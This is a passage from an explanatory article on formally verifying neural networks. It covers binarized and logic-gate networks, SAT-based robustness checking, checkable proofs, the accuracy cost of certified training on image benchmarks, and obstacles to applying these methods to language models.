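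Three of the four changes to the networks sped up verification much more than the change to the solver did. The speed-up for the digit networks was even larger than the table shows, because before the change some queries reached the one-hour time limit. But we can't multiply the network and solver speed-ups together, because Jia and Rinard measured the solver's gain on a different network, and the unmodified solver might have benefited more or less from the easier networks.

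Spreading the zeros barely reduced accuracy, but lowering the thresholds reduced it substantially on CIFAR-10. Even the mildest setting, which brought the solving time down to 0.010 seconds, lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 40.8%. The networks with lower thresholds did withstand attacks more often, so they gained some robustness as well as speed in exchange for the lost accuracy.

Jia and Rinard also compared their binarized networks with real-valued ones of the same architectures, trained for stable neurons. For the small network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the total time per image was 66 seconds for the real-valued version and 0.03 seconds for the binarized one. This speedup of about 2,400 times comes from both the solver and the network. Jia and Rinard describe the certified accuracies as comparable in most cases, but here the binarized network's was 26%, compared with 46% for the real-valued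 one. Its standard accuracy was also 15 points lower.

Fast exact verification also showed that tests based on attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. One of Jia and Rinard's binarized networks stayed correct under attack on 22.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, but the solver found that it was robust on only 11.1%. The attack missed about half of the weaknesses because a neuron that outputs only 1 or −1 provides little information about which small changes would help. Jia and Rinard improved the information available to the attack and added counterexamples from the solver to the training data. The share of images correct under attack was then 26.4%, and the share verified as robust was 22.6%.

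They also checked a property of a pair of digit classifiers that neither had been trained for. The pair rejects an image unless both classifiers agree, so an attack succeeds only if both make the same mistake. The solver settled these queries in 0.003 seconds on average. This supports the argument for choosing a form of network that is easy to verify instead of training for one property.

### Checkable proofs and counting

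*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves only the solver. Its solver also handles the counting rules directly, and it writes proofs that a separate program can check. On a set of robustness queries, it was 9 times faster than earlier methods that produced checkable proofs. It gave fully checked results for 99% of the queries, compared with 62% for the best earlier method.

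The same approach also applies to counting, which means estimating how many of the allowed inputs violate a property instead of checking whether any does. The new method was 218 times faster than the existing one and gave checked results for 86% of the queries, up from 4%.

The leading verifiers for real-valued networks don't yet offer proofs of this kind, so users have more reason to trust a result for a binarized network. They also get the result faster.

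### Networks made of gates and small tables

Each neuron in a logic-gate network is a gate such as AND, OR or XOR with two inputs, whereas a binarized neuron can have hundreds. The truth table for two inputs has four rows, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates, and each neuron's gate is learned during training.

Gradient-based training needs quantities that it can change gradually, so during training each signal is a number between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each neuron computes a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, and training adjusts the weights. Suppose a neuron's mixture is 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR, and its inputs are 0.9 and 0.8. The three gates give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26, and the neuron outputs

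0.7 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.26 ≈ 0.73.

After training, the developer keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which here is AND. The finished network is an ordinary Boolean circuit. Each class has its own group of output wires, and the network's prediction is the class with the most wires set to true.

Truth-table networks allow slightly larger neurons, with perhaps six binary inputs. During training, each neuron can contain a small real-valued network. Afterwards, the developer runs that network on all 64 input combinations and stores the outputs in a table, so the real-valued weights are no longer needed. The table can be described with at most 64 clauses. A neuron with 20 inputs would need a table with more than a million rows, so the neurons have to stay small.

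These constructions guarantee short formulas. A two-input gate needs at most four clauses, and the only large counting rules are in the final comparison between classes. Chip-design tools such as SAT sweeping can also work on the circuit directly. If the network has few layers, each output wire depends on only a few inputs. After six layers of two-input gates, a wire depends on at most 64 input bits.

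Logic-gate networks are easy to translate into clauses, but even a short formula can be hard to solve and may have no short proof. Multipliers and hash functions also consist of simple gates, and solvers fail on both. Developers often choose the connections in a logic-gate network at random, which may produce expander graphs, and many proofs that formulas are hard for resolution rely on such graphs. Training also doesn't supply the matching signals or reference model that engineers have when they verify a chip.

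### Is the loss of accuracy too high?

Whether networks built for verification are accurate enough to deploy depends on the task. Compared with adversarial training, certified training lowers standard accuracy by at most 0.6 points on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers it by 9 points at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and by 20 points at 8/255. Chip makers who restrict a synthesis tool to help the equivalence checker may get a slightly larger or slower chip, but it still computes the right function. A network that loses 20 points of accuracy gives wrong answers much more often, and proving that a wrong answer is stable has little value.

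Defenders of these methods can reply that the gap may narrow, and at small perturbations it has. In the stable-neuron study's comparison, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018 at a perturbation of 2/255 was 53.9%, from a network with 68.3% standard accuracy. By 2026, certified accuracy had reached 65.1% and standard accuracy 79.2%. Both rose by about 11 points, so developers did not give up standard accuracy to get the additional guarantees.

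At 8/255 there has been almost no progress with ReLU networks. The best result in the 2018 comparison was 35.2% certified accuracy and 54.2% standard accuracy, compared with 35.8% and 53.7% in 2026. The older figures are for slightly smaller changes and only 500 images, so there may have been a small improvement. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this size of change. SortNet's better result suggests that a different architecture might help, though its accuracy elsewhere is poor.

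Faster verifiers would not close the gap at 8/255. Melis and colleagues' network withstands attacks on 36.7% of images, and the verifier already proves robustness on 35.8%, so a perfect verifier could add less than one point. The remaining difficulty is training a network that is accurate, robust and easy to verify. A better verifier could help much more with the adversarially trained network, where attacks fail on 42% of images but the verifier proves robustness on almost none of them.

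Binarized networks now trail real-valued networks in certified accuracy. Jia and Rinard's best binarized network at 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 22.6% and a standard accuracy of 35.0%. In 2020 that certified accuracy was slightly better than the 20.3% of the comparable real-valued network, but the best real-valued networks of 2026 are 13 points ahead. Training methods for binarized networks may also improve, but these results don't show that binarized networks will catch up.

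### Size and language models

A second objection is that the networks are too small to matter. The largest dataset in these studies is a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On this dataset, De Palma's networks had an average standard accuracy of 28.6% and a certified accuracy of 14.1% for changes of 1/255. An adversarially trained network with the same seven-layer architecture had a standard accuracy of 40.3%.

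All of these studies applied their methods to image classifiers, and none to a large language model. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are language models, but their developers did not verify them.

Extending certified training to language models would be difficult. The error in interval bounds grows with depth. If the intervals doubled in width at every layer, they would be 128 times as wide after seven layers and about 10^30 times as wide after 100. Training can slow this growth, but in a deeper network it has to restrict the weights more tightly. The bounds would also have to be computed through the products of activations inside a transformer. Finally, developers would need a property to train for, which is harder to state for text than for images.

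Language-model developers may also be less willing to accept the cost. Weight sparsity alone made OpenAI's models far more expensive to train and run than ordinary ones. A developer could more easily use a small verifiable network for a narrow task, such as filtering requests or controlling a device, where lower accuracy may be acceptable and someone can write down the property to prove.
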